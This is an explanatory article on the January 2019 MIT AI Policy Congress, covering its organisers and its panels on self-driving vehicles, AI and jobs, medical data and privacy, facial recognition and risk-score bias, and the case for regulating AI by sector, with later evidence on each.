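# The MIT AI Policy Congress of January 2019

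## Who convened the Congress and how the day was arranged

The MIT AI Policy Congress was a one-day conference on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), held on Tuesday 15 January 2019 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It brought together former officials, executives, campaigners and computer scientists for seven panel discussions. An international group of experts also met at MIT that week to work on a draft set of principles for AI, and some of its members presented the draft to the Congress.

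### The hosts and what they wanted

Two MIT bodies hosted the event, according to the MIT Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) account *AI Policy Congress*, which Grace Abuhamad wrote for the organisers. One of them, the Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI), organised it. IPRI does technical research on public policy questions, and its subjects include privacy, cybersecurity, surveillance and trustworthy AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Daniel Weitzner*. Its early focus was closer to security, and CRN's *MIT Leaders Tackle Cybersecurity Threats With Hewlett Grant* reported its launch as the MIT Cybersecurity and Internet Policy Research Initiative. The money came from a Hewlett Foundation programme that gave $45 million to three universities, according to The Hill's *MIT wants to set drone cybersecurity policy*.

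Daniel Weitzner, IPRI's founding director, had been deputy chief technology officer for internet policy in the Obama White House. MIT Technology Review's *Daniel J. Weitzner* credits him with that administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and with work on internet policy at the OECD, whose AI experts came to MIT that week. R. David Edelman, who ran IPRI's Project on Technology, the Economy, and National Security, drew up the concept and agenda of the Congress. He had also worked in the Obama White House, as a special assistant to the president for economic and technology policy until January 2017. MIT Technology Review's *R. David Edelman* calls him lead organiser of the "annual" Congress, but no record of a second one has been found. MIT's next large effort on AI policy, the AI Policy Forum, began in 2020. MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Forum* presents it as a further step in work that IPRI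 first showed at the Congress.

The co-host was the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide research programme that was not quite a year old. MIT News' *MIT announces leadership of its Quest for Intelligence* dates its launch to 1 February 2018 and gives it two parts: "The Core", for the science of human and machine intelligence, and "The Bridge", for carrying the results into other disciplines. Antonio Torralba, a specialist in computer vision, became its first director that June. (MIT has since moved the Quest into its new computing college and, in 2025, renamed it after a donor, as the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence recounts.)

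The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body based in Paris, with 36 member countries in 2019. Its recommendations are not binding, but governments often copy them into national law. Steve Lohr made this point in the *New York Times* article that MIT CSAIL reproduces, citing the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. By January 2019 the OECD wanted to do something similar for AI and had set up AIGO, an expert group of more than 50 people, to do the preparatory work.

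MIT had its own reasons for holding the Congress that winter. In October 2018 it had announced the Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing, which would cover computer science, AI and the fields that use them, as well as the ethics and policy of computing. Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave $350 million. MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future* put the total commitment at $1 billion, and the college's *MIT Reshapes Itself to Shape the Future* now puts it at $1.1 billion. At the Congress, Weitzner linked the event to the college, which he expected to produce new AI research and train students to build technology that meets society's needs.

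The organisers wanted the day to change policymakers' attitudes to AI. Weitzner told MIT News (*AI, the law, and our future*) he hoped they would leave with a sense that AI "is not some immovable object", and that government and computer scientists could shape it together. In his opening remarks, Edelman said that researchers have to design systems that deserve trust, policymakers have to act on sound technical advice, and civil society groups have to keep checking whether the public is getting what it expects. He also criticised the technology industry's habits, saying that "the era of moving fast and breaking everything is over" in areas of public trust.

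### One day, two days or three

MIT News and IPRI both give the date of the Congress as 15 January 2019. Some pages, including the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The first MIT AI Policy Congress*, give 18 January. The institute's list of the day's three main issues repeats the subheadings of the MIT News report word for word, and that report's web address contains the date 18 January, so the institute probably mistook the publication date for the event date. The report places the Congress "on Tuesday", but 18 January was a Friday.

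Mobile ID World, a trade publication, names IPRI and the OECD as hosts and omits the Quest. This looks like a misreading of the MIT News report, from which its quotations appear to come. MIT News writes that IPRI organised the Congress "alongside" an OECD meeting, which does not mean that the OECD helped organise it. The OECD's people attended as prominent guests.

Sources describe the length of the event differently. MIT News mentions a two-day OECD meeting next to the one-day Congress, while Lohr describes "a three-day gathering" of panels, debate and a class in machine learning. The World Privacy Forum, whose director sat in AIGO, announced the group's third meeting for 15 to 17 January in a notice titled *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*. The OECD's background note, in the 2020 edition of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), says AIGO met at MIT "back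 to back with the MIT AI Policy Congress". An index of posts on the MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative's *MIT CSAIL AI Action Plan Recommendations* (2025) dates the machine learning class, which the MIT computer scientist Hal Abelson taught to the OECD visitors, to Wednesday 16 January.

All of this fits if the Congress was on Tuesday, the OECD's two days were Wednesday and Thursday, and Lohr and the World Privacy Forum counted all three days as one event. This is an inference, since no timetable for the week has turned up.

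### Torralba's primer

The Congress opened with remarks from Weitzner and Edelman and a talk by Torralba on what AI could do at the time. His talk and the panel debates that followed were mostly about machine learning.

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. A programmer working by rules would have to spell out in code what a dog looks like from every angle, which nobody has managed to do well. With machine learning, the programmer collects thousands of photographs that people have already labelled and starts from a model, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model takes in the pixels of a photograph and puts out a guess. A training program compares the guess with the label, works out which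 way to nudge each parameter so that the error would shrink, nudges them all slightly, and goes on to the next photographs. Written out, training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error over $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, and $L$ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The developers then test the model on photographs that were not in the training set, and its error rate is the share it mislabels. A neural network is a model made of simple units in layers, and a deep neural network has many layers.

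Torralba told the audience that deep networks had begun to perform notably well only a few years earlier, and that error rates had been falling ever since people started using them. He cited as a milestone image classification, the sorting of pictures into a fixed set of categories, at which an AI system had outperformed the average human by 2015. MIT CSAIL's account does not name the test, but it was presumably ImageNet, a contest with 1,000 categories. Classifying images is a narrower skill than seeing in the ordinary sense, because a program can label a street scene correctly without being able to predict what is about to happen in it. Torralba also said that the amount of data used to train a system was equivalent to all the data a toddler has taken in since birth. There is no record of how he measured either amount, so the comparison is best taken as an illustration.

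He was modest about his overview, saying that the future of AI is very difficult to know but "it's even harder to know what the present is".

Torralba's main practical worry was data. A model learns only from the examples it gets, so a field advances roughly as fast as its researchers can collect them. Language researchers have plenty of text, while health researchers have much less data, partly because the law protects medical records more strictly. Lohr reports that Torralba thought access to data would be "the most important thing" for advancing science, and that he argued private holders will not share their data until there are rules on privacy and liability. On this account, the lack of rules holds research back, because a hospital that does not know what it would be liable for has good reason to keep its records to itself.

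If the people who collect the data leave some groups out, or record the results of past unfairness, the model will reproduce the gap or the unfairness, and people will trust it less. Torralba connected this to explainability, which is how well people can be told why an AI system gave a particular output. When a system uses hand-written rules, someone can, at least in principle, explain an output by pointing to the line of code that decided the case. A deep network's output instead depends on all of its parameters together, and no single parameter means anything to a reader.

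Torralba said researchers were working on ways to take trained networks apart and find out what the pieces do. But for the moment, the best available explanation might be the way the system represents its data, which is much less than what a patient or a defendant would mean by a reason. There might also be a trade-off, at least for now, between accuracy and explainability. A short checklist for granting loans is easy to explain but will miss many patterns. A deep network may catch those patterns without showing which one counted against an applicant. The policymakers at MIT faced the question, posed by Lohr, of whether regulators should simply test the results of a system whose decisions nobody can explain, as an examiner tests a driver.

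### The panels and the speakers

IPRI arranged most of the day by field. According to Abuhamad, it did so because it saw general principles as a necessary start but thought concrete solutions needed separate conversations in each sector, along with some exchange between sectors. The organisers set a question for each panel in advance. The table lists shortened versions of these questions and the speakers whom MIT News connects with each subject.

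| Panel | The organisers' question | Speakers in MIT News |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation and safety | How much safety risk is acceptable, who decides, and how should developers build and validate systems in the meantime? | Daniela Rus, John-Paul Clarke |
| Manufacturing and labor | Where is AI displacing workers, and what is the answer today and tomorrow? | Erik Brynjolfsson |
| Healthcare | How can medical decisions benefit from AI and still be safe, reliable and equitable? | Regina Barzilay, Tom Price, Jason Furman |
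| Criminal justice and fairness | How can we find and control bias in new systems that reflect old social and legal inequities? | Jim Baker, Carol Rose |
| National security and defense | Can arms control work for technologies that are partly open-source, so that anyone may copy them? | None |
| International perspectives | How do international organisations reach consensus on issues that countries have not settled at home? | None |
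| Toward the governance of AI systems | What concrete steps should policymakers, researchers, companies and citizens take? | None |

It is a little uncertain whether Price and Furman sat on the panel, because MIT News quotes them in the exchanges after Barzilay's talk on health care but does not say so outright.

MIT News counts 25 speakers. Rus directed CSAIL, and Clarke was vice president of strategic technologies at United Technologies, an aerospace and industrial company. Brynjolfsson directed the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy and taught at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Barzilay was an MIT professor of computer science who used machine learning to detect breast cancer. Price had been secretary of health and human services under President Trump, and Furman, by then at the Harvard Kennedy School, had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Baker, a lecturer at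 Harvard Law School, was a former general counsel of the FBI. Rose was executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. The MIT News report also quotes Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, without assigning him to a panel.

Weitzner, Edelman and Torralba bring the total to twelve names, which leaves at least thirteen speakers unidentified, including some of the most senior. MIT News mentions two former White House chiefs of staff without naming them, and former cabinet secretaries, of whom it names only Price. The "homeland security and defense policy chiefs" are also unnamed. Lohr adds several national officials, including Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, and Elissa Strome, who oversaw AI strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. But he was writing about all three days and doesn't say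 that either of them attended the Congress itself.

The original programme would settle most of these questions, but it has not been found. The closest available document is the invitation, MIT CSAIL's *MIT AI Policy Congress*, which describes a "daylong, agenda-setting conversation" but lists no speakers. The organisers' wording changed from "national security and war" in the invitation to "national security and defense" in the later account.

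The surviving accounts come mostly from the hosts. Peter Dizikes, who wrote the MIT News report, worked for the university's press office. IPRI published posts on the panels about transport, work, health, criminal justice and international affairs, but its index has no entry that is recognisably about national security. Lohr's is the main independent account, and it picks out themes from the week instead of following the day's events. The 2020 edition of the OECD's background note mentions the Congress by name and places the January meeting at MIT, but the 2026 edition records only that the expert group "held four meetings".

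## The panels on transport, work and health

### Transport

The organisers asked the transport panel how much risk people should accept from self-driving vehicles, and who should decide. In September 2018 the head of the engineering association SAE International said that the cars then on sale offered "Level 2" automation at best, according to Axios' *The Road Forward* (2018). SAE's scale runs from 0 to 5, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) explains. A Level 2 car can steer and control its own speed, but the driver has to supervise it. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and hands control back when those conditions end. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no driver within set limits. A Level 5 car would need no driver anywhere, but nobody has deployed one.

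Daniela Rus told the panel that autonomous vehicles might be possible in some slow, simple environments within about five years, MIT News reports. She was more doubtful about fast, complicated traffic, and said the vehicles struggled in bad weather. Partly for these reasons, many designs kept a human driver in reserve. Rus saw a problem with this, because a reserve driver has to take over at once, and studies were finding that drivers need about nine seconds.

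Nine seconds is a long time on a motorway. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres every second, so the distance it travels before the driver has control is

$$d = v\,t \approx 29\ \text{m/s} \times 9\ \text{s} \approx 260\ \text{m}.$$

MIT News does not identify the studies, and the time must depend on what the driver was doing beforehand. But even in half that time, a car at freeway speed travels 130 metres with nobody properly in charge. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in nine seconds, and it can usually stop and wait for help. Stopping in a freeway lane is much more dangerous.

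The delay matters most for Level 3, which lets drivers look away from the road. A Level 3 car has to detect a situation it can't handle 260 metres in advance, or else drive safely on its own until the driver is ready. If it can do that in any situation, it hardly needs the driver and is close to Level 4. Level 2 has a different weakness, because it relies on the driver to watch the road all the time, and a driver who needs nine seconds to react has stopped supervising. In an article for ETF Trends, Rus wrote that the way forward was to raise the level of autonomy, and that her laboratory was working on it.

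The panel also discussed ships and aircraft. John-Paul Clarke said of automated flight that "you can't look into your AI co-pilot's eyes and judge their confidence." A pilot can often tell from a colleague's voice or face that something is wrong. A machine could display a confidence figure instead, but a reading of 90% helps only if the machine is right in about nine out of ten such cases, and a pilot can't check that in the cockpit. The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative has since worked on the related problem of getting autonomous vehicles to explain their actions simply enough for a distracted person to follow.

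Rus's five years ended in January 2024. That March, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published plans to expand its service across four cities, in a post that the Congressional Research Service cites. By November 2026 it was carrying passengers without drivers in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Her timing was therefore about right, but she was probably too cautious about the setting, since city streets are complex, even though traffic on them is slow. In mid-2025, the driverless services were in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas, where the big cities get little snow. That fits her point about weather, though the companies may have had other reasons for choosing those states.

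Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from them after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, which ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes as temporary. These incidents don't show that speed itself was the problem. The cars failed to handle unusual road layouts and police directing traffic, which are closer to what Rus meant by complicated situations.

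Waymo's average record is still good. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's result as 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 expected from human drivers.

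The comparison depends on a fair human benchmark for the same sort of driving. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But the two analyses find differences in the same direction, and the gaps are large enough that a somewhat wrong benchmark would probably not reverse them.

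The panel's question about thresholds is still open because regulators and companies have no agreed test for automated vehicles. The Congressional Research Service found no standard way to evaluate vehicles from Level 2 to Level 4, and noted that federal safety standards mostly assume a human driver. California has decided for itself, and did not base its decision on average crash rates. A state may refuse to accept a particular mistake, such as driving in among road workers, even from a fleet that crashes less often than people do.

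### Manufacturing and labour

Erik Brynjolfsson told the labour panel that much of the worry about AI displacing workers came more from fear than from reality. He said machine learning covered far fewer skills than most jobs need, and he expected that to remain true "for a number of years". His research had found no occupation in which machine learning could "run the table", or do every task. Many jobs would need redesigning, he said, but this would happen over "years, if not decades".

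The research behind this was *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018). They took 964 occupations with 18,156 tasks from O*NET, a database that breaks American occupations down into tasks. Many of the tasks were similar, so they grouped them into 2,069 work activities. Online crowd workers then scored how well each activity suited machine learning by rating 23 statements about it on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten people scored each activity, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. One criterion was whether a task's actions and results were measurable enough for a machine to learn the link between them.

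The average score was 3.47. Individual tasks ranged from 2.38 to 4.48, but whole occupations only from 2.78, for massage therapists, to 3.9, for concierges. Economists scored 3.46, almost exactly average. The range for occupations is narrower because nearly every job mixes tasks that suit machine learning with others that don't. Scores were only weakly correlated with an occupation's place in the wage ranking (−0.14). Brynjolfsson and his co-authors concluded that firms would have to split jobs into tasks and recombine them in new ways. A machine that cheaply does half the tasks in a job is of limited use until the firm redesigns the job.

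Tom Mitchell, a co-author, used dermatology as an example in Neuroscience News' *How Machine Learning May Change Jobs*. A program trained on more than 130,000 labelled examples had detected skin cancers better than a dermatologist, but dermatologists do many things besides looking at lesions. Mitchell expected them to get better at their jobs and have more time for patients.

The study supports "run the table" less firmly than Brynjolfsson made it sound. He and his co-authors wrote that "few (if any)" jobs could be fully automated, which is a little weaker than none. They also counted how many of an occupation's tasks scored above the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of all tasks, so a high score means that a task looked more suitable than most, not that a machine could already do it. They acknowledged that the scores reflect technical feasibility and leave out cost, law and custom. They also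 acknowledged that the scores describe machine learning as it was at the time, so later advances would require a new set of questions.

Those advances came quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four years after the Congress. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise in AI systems' scores on a software engineering benchmark from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. His expectation that machine learning would stay narrow has held up less well than anything else he said on the panel.

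His expectation of slow change in workplaces has held up better, at least in factories. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, draws on a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing sites. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. Managers most often gave cost and the lack of a suitable use as reasons for not using it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared data from 2017 and 2021 and found that AI lowered productivity and profits in the short run, especially at older firms, with gains coming later. It also led plants to cut labour and buy more robots.

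The best test so far for the wider economy is the paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

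Workers aged 22 to 25 have done much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Most of it comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

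It is unclear whether AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the original findings, published in August 2025, to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect than the ADP data. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they call the patterns descriptive and say they cannot yet determine the cause.

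If AI is responsible for much of the gap, the 2018 method would have missed it, because that method measured whether a machine could do all the tasks in an occupation. A firm can stop hiring juniors long before that point by giving the simpler tasks to software and keeping its experienced staff for the rest. The newer findings are consistent with this, since employment has weakened for young people in work that relies on written, teachable knowledge and grown for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice.

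### Health care

Regina Barzilay spoke on the health panel as both a researcher and a former patient. She specialised in natural language processing until 2014, when she learned that she had breast cancer. According to the National Academy of Medicine, she was upset that "all these great technologies are not translated into patient care". At the Congress she presented her work on using machine learning to read mammograms and catch cancer earlier. She looked to policymakers for more data and for testing across different populations.

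Her team has also built a tool that estimates how likely a patient is to develop cancer in the next five years. A program that detects tumours can be trained on scans that doctors have marked as showing a tumour or not, but one that predicts them needs old scans paired with records of what later happened to each patient, because nobody can tell that from the scan alone. Hospitals hold such records, but the law tightly restricts access to them, as Antonio Torralba had complained earlier in the day.

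In the article that MIT CSAIL reproduces, Steve Lohr asked whether doctors should simply follow a system that predicts breast cancer better than humans on average. "It's very clear — you have to use it," Barzilay said. The argument is strong, because doctors who ignore the better method will miss cancers that it would have caught.

A machine that outperforms doctors "on average" can still do worse for some patients. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer, 900 from a group well represented in the training data and 100 from a group that is not. Doctors find 80% of the cancers in both groups, or 800 in all. The machine finds 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, or 870 in all. It finds more cancers overall, but women in the second group are worse off with it. Barzilay's call for testing across populations is consistent with her other position, because such testing can reveal this gap.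 A hospital could also use the machine alongside its doctors, which may catch cases that either would miss alone.

Hospitals have been slower to adopt AI than Barzilay hoped. When ABC News' *Healthcare providers say artificial intelligence could transform medicine* covered the five-year prediction tool, doctors at the Mass General Cancer Center were testing it with her, but it had not reached clinical trials. At the time, doctors at Mass General Brigham were using generative AI to write up patient visits and said it saved them hours. A later model in her field, Sybil, came out in 2022 and predicts lung cancer risk over six years from a CT scan. The MIT Jameel Clinic reports that hospitals around the world are introducing it. "The technology to save lives is here. We're just not using it," Barzilay said on ODSC's podcast *AI Can Predict Disease*. She added that a doctor can't practise oncology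 without blood tests but can still practise medicine without AI.

According to MIT News, Tom Price called de-identified patient data "absolutely the key" to further progress, referring to records with names and other direct identifiers removed. Some MIT researchers in the audience replied that it is virtually impossible to make patient data totally anonymous.

For example, a hospital might release a file without names, and somebody could compare it with a list of local residents.

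| Source | ZIP code | Date of birth | Sex | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital file | 02139 | 14 March 1961 | F | Breast cancer, 2018 |
| List of residents | 02139 | 14 March 1961 | F | The name Jane Doe |

If only one woman in that ZIP code has that date of birth, the hospital has disclosed Jane Doe's cancer. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations. In a ZIP code with 10,000 residents spread evenly across them, about 84% of people would share their combination with nobody else. If the hospital gives only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations with about 62 people in each, so the match no longer identifies her.

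Researchers can often manage without exact birthdays, but work like Barzilay's has to follow each patient for years. Someone who knows roughly when a neighbour was in hospital may be able to identify them from a sequence of scans, diagnoses and operations as easily as from a birthday. Blurring those dates as well removes some of the records' scientific value. Price and his critics were both partly right. Removing names stops casual snooping and makes a lot of research acceptable, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity against someone who has a reason to identify a patient and a second list to match against the records.

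Daniel Weitzner said that since perfect anonymity was not available, "we should agree on what are the permissible uses and the impermissible uses" of the data and hold people accountable for breaking the rules. A hospital could then share detailed records for cancer research, while the law would forbid employers to use them in hiring. Such rules are hard to enforce because someone has to notice the misuse, and they do little for a patient whose records have already spread across the internet.

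Technical work since then has made another approach possible. The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative develops tools for machine learning on encrypted data, which let a program learn from records that its operators cannot read. The initiative says these tools work well when the task is well understood in advance, such as adapting a public model to a private dataset. They would reduce the need to hand over files like the one in the table, but people could still use the finished model in ways patients would object to.

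The obvious example was an insurer refusing to cover people because a program can tell they will probably fall ill later in life. Jason Furman thought the best remedy lay outside AI, in preventing insurers from denying care because of pre-existing conditions, as the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, does. An insurer that must accept everyone gains much less from knowing who will get cancer. Like Weitzner's remedy, Furman's prohibits the harmful act and leaves the data available for research. But the Act covers health insurance, so it does not stop a life insurer from asking about the same risks. Furman was more worried about too little AI than too much, and told the audience that "the real problem with artificial intelligence is we don't have enough of it".

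## The panels on criminal justice and defence, and the case for rules by sector

### Criminal justice and fairness

While Furman wanted more AI, Carol Rose worried on the criminal justice panel that police and courts would buy too much of it, or the wrong kind. "Sometimes I worry we have an AI hammer looking for a nail," she said. MIT News reports that she saw "tremendous promise" in the technology if data scientists and police worked together, but said that some "junk science" had already got into tools on sale to law enforcement.

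Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, said it was "obvious" that government bodies have to be transparent about what they do with AI. According to CSET's *AI for Judges*, the FBI ran more than 390,000 facial recognition searches of federal and state databases between 2011 and 2019. Those databases included visa and licence records, so most of the people in them were presumably not suspects.

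Little else from the panel is on record. The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative lists a post about it by Nicolas Rothbacher, "The Application of AI in Criminal Justice", but the post could not be found. Steve Lohr's article, which MIT CSAIL reproduces, mentions two cases that campaigners were citing at the time: software that failed to recognise the faces of Black women, and crime-prediction programs in courtrooms that discriminated against African Americans. Lohr blames skewed data for both. The data was skewed in different ways, though, and only the problem with the face software was fairly simple to fix.

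Rose named Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab as a leader in testing such tools. In testimony to Massachusetts legislators, Buolamwini (2019) described how facial analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Her best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The two researchers labelled each face by skin type and gender, then had three companies' programs guess whether it was a man's or a woman's. The programs made these errors:

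| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

For darker-skinned women, two of the programs had error rates closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to their own error rates for white men.

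Training reduces a program's average error, and a small group has little effect on an average. If darker-skinned women appear in 5% of the training photographs and the program gets a third of them wrong, those mistakes add less than two percentage points to its overall error, so fixing them would do little to lower the average. As in the cancer example, the problem is hard to see in the overall figure, especially if darker-skinned women are just as rare in the test photographs.

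More varied photographs can largely fix this. Later in January 2019 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published a second test, in which Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% and IBM's to 17%. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

Guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police usually want software to do. When the US standards agency NIST tested matching programs in December 2019, many produced false matches for Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white ones, though the gap was small in some of the most accurate programs. Gilani (2024) recounts in *Senators Explore AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions* that Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after software wrongly matched him to a photograph from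 the shop. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Massachusetts had already passed a law in 2020 that requires police to get a court order for most facial recognition searches.

Court risk scores are harder to fix. They estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date, based on factors such as age and criminal record. The law professor Deborah Hellman recalled on a panel at UVA Law that much of the public argument began with an exposé of one such tool, COMPAS, by the news organisation ProPublica. In 2016, ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who went two years without a new charge, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the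 same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

Both findings can be true at once. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, and suppose that police rearrest 500 people in the first and 250 in the second. A tool flags some people in each group as high risk. In both groups it catches 60% of those whom police go on to rearrest, and in both groups 60% of its flags prove correct. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But in the first group it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who stay out of trouble, or 40%, and in the second only 100 of 750, or 13%. In general,

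$$\text{false flag rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot s$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that police rearrest, $v$ is the share of flags that prove correct, and $s$ is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had flagged. If $v$ and $s$ are the same for both groups, the group with the higher $p$ has more false flags, unless the tool makes no mistakes at all. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and that is a question for the law more than for programmers.

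The rearrest figures are also suspect, because arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 residents sell drugs in each of two neighbourhoods, and police catch a quarter of the sellers in one and half in the other. Their records will show 50 offenders in the first and 100 in the second. A model that fits those records perfectly will treat people from the second neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. Testing will not reveal this error, because the test data come from the same police, and collecting more arrests of the same kind will not correct it.

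Lohr quotes Rose asking whether the authorities would "just" make "the current racist system more effective" or get rid of the bias embedded in it. A risk score that predicts arrests very accurately could make the system more effective without removing its bias.

Later critics of risk scores mostly tried to limit their use. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* found serious shortcomings in the tools and held that courts should not detain anyone on a score alone. It was more open to using scores to release more people automatically before trial. This distinction is sensible because if a tool overestimates the danger from people whom police watch closely, those it still rates as low risk are probably safe to release. One speaker at a February 2020 event objected that the tools measure the person, including family and friends,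 and leave out the conditions in which the person lives (transcript in Brookings 2020).

Judges who don't use risk scores have biases of their own, and money bail keeps people in jail because they are poor. A flawed tool might therefore still improve on what a court does now, but a defendant needs some way to check its scores. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores even though the company that made the tool kept its method secret. The Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age* objects that an opaque system is "an accuser the defendant cannot face". On that view, Baker's transparency requires more than an agency announcing that it uses AI.

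Rose's complaint about salesmanship still holds. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of under-resourced police departments, prosecutors' offices and courts that lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools rigorously, while vendors market to them directly.

### National security and defence

There is no record of how the defence panel responded to the organisers' question of whether arms control can work for technologies that are partly open source. MIT News reports nothing from the panel, and Lohr's article doesn't mention arms control. Some of the unnamed defence policy chiefs may have sat on the panel, but that is a guess.

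### General rules or rules by sector

R. David Edelman had organised most of the day by field, and in his closing remarks he asked whether the law should be organised that way too. He said policymakers work with "very different bodies of law" and would have to ask how meaningful general regulations are, or whether medicine, criminal justice and transport each need specific answers. He also wondered whether "AI governance" was the right frame, since it might soon be that "all governance deals with AI issues, one way or another".

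The panels had given him plenty of support. The argument over patients' records was about privacy and consent, while the one over self-driving cars, for which American states already wrote their own rules, was about crashes. A risk score in a bail hearing raises the question of the defendant's right to answer the case against him. A single rule covering all of these would have to be so vague that it would give a judge or an engineer little guidance.

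Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, makes the fullest case for dividing regulation among agencies by area. He argues that several agencies will be needed because machine learning programs differ enormously in type and use, and even the same program can perform differently as it takes in new data. He expects specialised agencies to still find the job difficult, given the variety of programs they will face. He wants them to hire data scientists and use flexible methods such as management-based regulation, which requires a company to have a sound process for finding and controlling risks but lets it decide how to design its product.

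Some problems that people blame on AI may not need AI rules. Furman's remedy for insurers who predict illness was health insurance law. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, applies similar reasoning to a long list of concerns. It recommends a national breach notification law for leaks of personal data, which would apply whether or not the company used AI. It recommends research funding and industry standards to address models that reveal sensitive information from their training data. It reserves AI-specific regulation for cases such as government surveillance.

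Relying only on rules by sector leaves gaps, because some sectors have no regulator. In the United States, one federal agency reviews medical devices and another sets vehicle safety standards. Policing has no equivalent, and the buyers whom Astrachan and colleagues describe can hardly test the products themselves. A general law could require vendors to test their products before selling them to any customer.

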